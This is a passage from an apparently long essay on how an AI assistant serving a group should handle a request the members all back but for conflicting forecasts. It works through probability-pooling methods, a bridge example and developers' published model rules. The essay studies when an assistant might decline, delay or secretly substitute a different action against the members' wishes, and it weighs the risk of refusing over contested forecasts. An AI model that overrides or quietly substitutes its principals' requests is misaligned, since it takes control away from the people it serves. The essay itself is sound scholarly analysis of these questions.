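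Nehring would let the partners refuse. Anyone who insists on 25% is telling each partner that he should hold a different forecast given what he already knows. Nehring calls this a classic paternalistic argument. He replies that reasonable people may start from different probabilities, so the disagreement doesn't show that either partner has reasoned badly. He also replies that people have a right to make mistakes in matters of their own interest. He expects most economists to accept the partners' decision.

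Nehring reaches a different conclusion if the two people are trustees managing money for a child. They have no personal stake, and their judgments matter only as information about what would be good for the child. A right to make mistakes with one's own money doesn't extend to somebody else's. He argues that the trustees, as a group, may rightly adopt the pooled 25% and invest, although each alone would refuse.

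He admits that this looks paradoxical, because a single trustee with a forecast of 9% would be right not to invest. He argues that a group responsible for a decision can have a belief of its own, which summarizes its members' beliefs and need not replace them. Even if one accepts this, it justifies use of the pooled figure by the trustees but not by their assistant. The assistant can calculate the pooled figure of 25%, show the trustees why it differs from 9% and ask which figure the fund should act on.

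Nehring's partners gain or lose money together, so neither profits from the other's error, whereas in the bridge case the modernizers gain most in the outcome that ruins the traditionalists. The right to make a mistake still protects the traditionalists' choice, but it doesn't entitle the modernizers to the assistant's help in profiting from that choice. They are entitled to that help only if the traditionalists give informed consent.

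### Acting on a pooled forecast

If the assistant overrides the request, it needs a forecast to act on. The obvious candidate is 42.5%, the average of 5% and 80%. At that probability, the bridge's expected value is 0.425 × (−10) + 0.575 × 2 = −3.1 for the traditionalists and 0.425 × 10 + 0.575 × 1 ≈ 4.8 for the modernizers, for a total of about 1.7.

So the average forecast doesn't settle whether the assistant should override the request. If the assistant maximizes total utility, with equal weights, it builds the bridge, and the modernizers gain while the traditionalists lose. If it requires every camp to gain under the pooled forecast, it refuses. The assistant doesn't need a forecast to apply the first rule to this bridge. Transformation is worth 10 − 10 = 0 to the two camps together and convenience is worth 3, so if p is the chance of transformation, the total is 3 × (1 − p), which is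 never negative. To apply the second rule, it needs to know only whether p is above one in six.

Other pooling methods give different figures. A geometric average multiplies the two probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root, and rescales the figures to add up to 1. Skipping the square root is correct when both camps started at 50% and then gathered separate evidence.

| Method | Chance of transformation | Modernizers expect | Traditionalists expect | Total |
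|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 42.5% | 4.8 | −3.1 | 1.7 |
| Geometric average | 31.5% | 3.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Multiplication | 17.4% | 2.6 | −0.1 | 2.5 |

All three figures are above one in six, so an assistant that protects each camp would refuse the request whichever method it used. But by the last figure, it would be denying the traditionalists a convenience they want in order to save them from an expected loss of less than 0.1. If their forecast were 4% instead of 5%, multiplication would give 14.3%, which is below one in six, and the assistant would build.

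The methods disagree because nobody has found one with every attractive property. Dietrich shows what goes wrong with ordinary averages by using new numbers for the two gentlemen's duel. The first gentleman gives an 85% chance that he is stronger, 5% that the second is stronger, and 10% that the second has a better weapon. The second gentleman's figures are 15%, 15% and 70%. If the first wins, the duel is worth 1 to him and 0 to the second. If the second wins, it is worth −5 to the first and 1 to the second. Both want to fight. Averaging their utilities makes a win for the first worth 0.5 and a win for the second worth −2, so the pooled verdict is against the duel.

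Then everyone learns that the second gentleman doesn't have a better weapon. An observer could pool the old forecasts and update the result, or pool the forecasts after the gentlemen have updated them.

| Method | Pooled chance that the first gentleman wins | Pooled value of the duel |
|---|---|---|
| Average, then update | 83% | 0.08 |
| Update, then average | 72% | −0.19 |
| Geometric average, in either order | 80% | 0.01 |

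With ordinary averages, the same people and the same news can lead to opposite verdicts, depending on whether the assistant polls the members before or after the news arrives. An assistant that works with a group for months could run into this repeatedly, because it receives evidence all the time. Dietrich points out that a group with this flaw can't carry out stable plans, and that someone could exploit it with a sequence of bets. He proves that geometric averages are the only pooling rules that avoid the problem while preserving unanimous forecasts and responding smoothly to changes in them. The plain multiplication in the bridge table also updates consistently, but it doesn't preserve unanimity, since it turns two forecasts of 80% into 94%.

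Geometric averages have their own defect, since they can depend on how finely someone divides the possibilities. Suppose the assistant asks separately about transformation through trade and through migration. The modernizers say 70% and 10%, and the traditionalists say 1% and 4%. The totals are still 80% and 5%, and the ordinary average is still 42.5%, but the geometric average of the chance of transformation falls from 31.5% to about 25%. Dietrich replies that ordinary averages aren't reliably stable in practice either, because people often change their forecasts when a question draws their attention to new possibilities.

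Nehring shows that some choice of this kind is unavoidable when a decision has many parts. Suppose, with invented figures, that three owners will launch a product if its chance of success is above 50%. It succeeds if, in at least one of three countries, the regulator approves it and a distributor agrees to sell it. The owners regard these six approvals and agreements as independent events.

In one version, each owner is confident about a different country, giving a 90% chance to each of the two events there and 10% to each of the other four. Each owner puts the chance of success at about 81%, so all three want to launch. In another version, each owner gives a 90% chance to one event in each of two countries, and no two owners are confident about the same event. Each puts the chance of success at about 18%, so all three oppose launching.

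In both versions, every event has one owner at 90% and two at 10%. A rule that pools each event separately and treats the owners alike must therefore produce the same six probabilities, and the same decision, both times. That decision overrules a unanimous group in one of the versions. An assistant could avoid this by pooling only the owners' final estimates, but it would then discard their reasons, which pooling was meant to use.

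People who agree on a forecast may still disagree about the evidence for it. Dietrich imagines people who all strongly believe that leaving the European Union will harm the British economy. Some think government advisers predicted harm and told the truth. Others think the advisers denied it and were mistaken. A pooled forecast would show strong agreement, even though the two groups disagree about what the advisers said and how reliable they are.

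### Acting on the system's own forecast

Instead of pooling the members' forecasts, an assistant could combine their utilities with its own forecast. Mongin notes that the economists who favor this approach don't say where the forecast should come from, beyond a vague principle that it should reflect all relevant information. A language model is one practical source, since it can produce a probability for almost any question. Whether to act on that probability depends partly on how good such forecasts are.

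The Forecasting Research Institute uses ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, to compare models with people. In October 2025 it reported a score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate predictions. The score measures the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. Models had already overtaken ordinary members of the public. Based on the trend, the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a wide margin of error. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the gap may have narrowed or closed.

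That would be a good reason to show the camps a model's forecast, but a much weaker reason to act on one against their wishes. Forecasting benchmarks use questions that resolve within days or months, so that researchers can score the answers. The bridge question takes a generation to resolve, and nobody has a track record on questions like it. The answer also depends on how a particular country will respond to a change, and the people who live there may know things about the country that no model has access to.

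The accuracy an assistant needs also depends on how often the requests it gets are dangerous. Suppose that, among requests like the bridge, some carry an 80% chance of transformation and the rest carry 5%. Stopping a dangerous bridge leaves the traditionalists 7.6 better off, and stopping a harmless one leaves them 1.4 worse off. If one request in ten is dangerous, an assistant that classifies 63% of each kind correctly does the traditionalists more good than harm by overriding. If one in a hundred is dangerous, it has to be right about 95% of the time. These figures leave out the modernizers, who lose 8.2 whenever the assistant stops a dangerous bridge, slightly more than the traditionalists gain.

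A single assistant may also serve thousands of groups, so if it overrates the chance of transformation, it would block every such bridge it was asked to build. Human advisers tend to make different mistakes from one another, and some groups will find a better adviser. Members would also learn which opinions count against a request and leave them out of their messages, so the assistant would have less information the next time.

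Correcting forecasts is also hard to stop. Mongin cites an objection he finds powerful, that the "results" in these models are never final, because each is itself a bundle of further uncertain results. The traditionalists value transformation at −10 partly because of what they expect it to bring. They may believe, perhaps wrongly, that their children would move away or that nobody would buy handmade cloth. An assistant that replaces their 5% but keeps their −10 has corrected one forecast but not the others. If it corrects those too, it will soon be telling them what they ought to want.

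### Declining and substituting

The assistant can override the camps either by declining to build the bridge or by doing something else instead, such as starting a ferry service, building a footbridge that trucks can't use, or adding the closing clause that the members turned down.

Mongin's argument supports neither declining to build the bridge nor building the ferry instead, so the assistant needs a further reason for either. Declining is easier to justify, because the assistant has to show only that it should not be the one to build the bridge. To justify building the ferry, it would have to show that the ferry is better than the bridge for people who asked for the bridge, and that it is entitled to spend their money on the ferry.

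Declining also usually leaves the members in control, since they can hire another builder, produce better evidence or change their minds. Substituting something else uses up resources and may commit them to it before they can object. Hiding the substitution is worse, because the traditionalists would go on believing they had the bridge they ordered.

In Nehring's example, both partners have decided to keep their money. An assistant that trusted the pooled 25% would invest it for them, based on a forecast that neither holds. If that forecast is wrong, the partners lose money they had chosen not to risk. If the assistant had instead declined to make an investment they both wanted, they could have made it themselves the next morning.

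Declining can be as final as carrying out the request. If only the agent can sign the founders' deal before the offer expires, not signing ends the sale, and the agent would share responsibility for that.

### What should tip the balance

Much depends on which mistake the group can correct. If the assistant wrongly delays the bridge by a year, both camps lose a year's convenience. If it wrongly builds the bridge, the weavers may close their workshops for good. That favors delay, provided the year will bring new evidence, such as a survey of the neighbor's firms. Without new evidence, the assistant would face the same forecasts in a year, and the delay would amount to an unacknowledged refusal. For the founders, signing looks better, because they may find a sale at a known price easier to live with than losing the buyer.

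The members can consent only to risks to themselves. Both camps can accept a danger to their own way of life, but transformation would take about a generation, so many of the people who would live with it are children or not yet born. The neighbors across the river didn't vote either. Toward all these people, the voters are more like Nehring's trustees than his partners, and their right to make a mistake carries less weight. Nehring leaves open how to treat decisions that mix self-interest with responsibility for others, and most decisions about public works are of that kind.

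When Alice and Bob rate answers to train a chatbot, they may have firm opinions about the blunt answer, but neither will bear the consequences of publishing it to millions of readers. A developer who discounts their votes doesn't deprive them of control over their own lives. The case for honoring spurious unanimity is therefore much weaker in human feedback than in an office or a family, even when the forecasts conflict in the same way.

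It also matters whether the people who bear the loss are the ones whose forecast was wrong. If the bridge ruins the traditionalists, it will be because they accepted a risk they had heard described. Two parents might instead agree on a boarding school for their son, the mother because she expects him to love it and the father because he expects it to toughen him up by making him miserable. Their forecasts and values clash, as the camps' do, but the son bears the loss whichever parent is wrong. An assistant could reasonably book the bridge's engineers but decline to send the school its deposit.

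The argument from shared ownership, that groups will build separate systems if a joint one ignores their agreements, gives the AI some reason to carry out the request. But it depends on the group having an alternative to the joint system, so it is strongest in the cases where declining does the least harm.

For this, the assistant has to know who will bear the losses, whether anyone can undo them and whether the members could go ahead without its help, but not whose forecast is right. It can usually answer the first three questions more reliably than it can predict a country's next thirty years.

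### What developers' published rules say

The rules that companies publish for their models cover parts of this case. Anthropic's current constitution for its Claude models, published on January 21, 2026, relies mostly on judgment and has few strict rules. It asks Claude to consider, among other things, a person's immediate request, the deeper goal behind it, their right to make their own decisions and their long-term wellbeing.

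The traditionalists are asking for a bridge, and their deeper goal is to keep their way of life while making it a little easier. Respect for their decision favors building it, but concern for their wellbeing favors at least warning them again. Anthropic says Claude should voice its concerns and then comply when a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. The assistant is in much the same position with the two camps, except that the bridge belongs to more than one user.

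By default, the constitution gives Anthropic the most trust, then operators (the businesses that build products with Claude), then users. This ranking helps when an operator's instruction conflicts with a user's, but it doesn't help Claude choose between the camps, because both are users and have given the same instruction.

Several other provisions affect how Claude should override a request, if it does so at all. It should be open about declining, like a conscientious objector, although it need not give its reasons. Anthropic also considers it a fault to water down a task without telling the user why, which would rule out secretly building the footbridge. Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm in the world, even if asked, and it should weigh the interests of people it doesn't work for. The conflicting forecasts would lead people to disagree about whether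 the provision on irreversible harm covers the bridge, since someone who expects transformation could apply it and someone who doesn't would see no harm to prevent.

Anthropic also warns against refusing too readily. It says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and it doesn't want Claude to refuse reasonable requests over unlikely harms. By default, Claude should not volunteer personal opinions on contested political topics, though it may discuss the arguments. Whether foreign trade will destroy a traditional society could easily be such a topic. An assistant that kept its forecast to itself in conversation but refused to build because of it would technically follow that rule, while giving its opinion far more effect than stating it would.

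OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), consists mostly of direct instructions to its models, according to its overview. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the "chain of command" at its core as a framework for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. The document also covers instructions that leave gaps, especially for agents, which have to fill in details while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. The bridge order leaves no gaps and conflicts with no other instruction, so neither provision reveals a problem with it.

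A revision of August 18, 2026 comes closer. It clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. If a traditionalist writes that the neighbor's firms have no interest in the country, a model can treat that claim as a premise and check it. But the request "build the bridge" contains no premise, and a forecast of 5% isn't false in the way a wrong date is. Both that forecast and the modernizers' 80% may be poorly supported.

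An article in Lawfare argues that Anthropic's hierarchy leaves ultimate authority with the company, with little explanation of what this means for developers and end users. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix 2026) argues more broadly that alignment is a matter of governance. People have to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to get there, and the communities it affects need ways to contest the answer. If an assistant may overrule a unanimous group, the group should at least know who gave the assistant that power and where to appeal.

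A group can settle some of this in advance. Anthropic lets operators restrict what Claude does by default, so a town council that deployed Claude as its assistant could tell it to wait thirty days when forecasts conflict, or to build only after a second vote. If the modernizers ran the council, they might instead tell it to keep quiet about the conflict. Anthropic says that Claude should generally follow operators when their goals conflict with users' goals, but not when this means withholding information from users in ways that damage their interests. The traditionalists would have a strong claim to that protection, because the council would be hiding from them that it expects the bridge to end their way of life.
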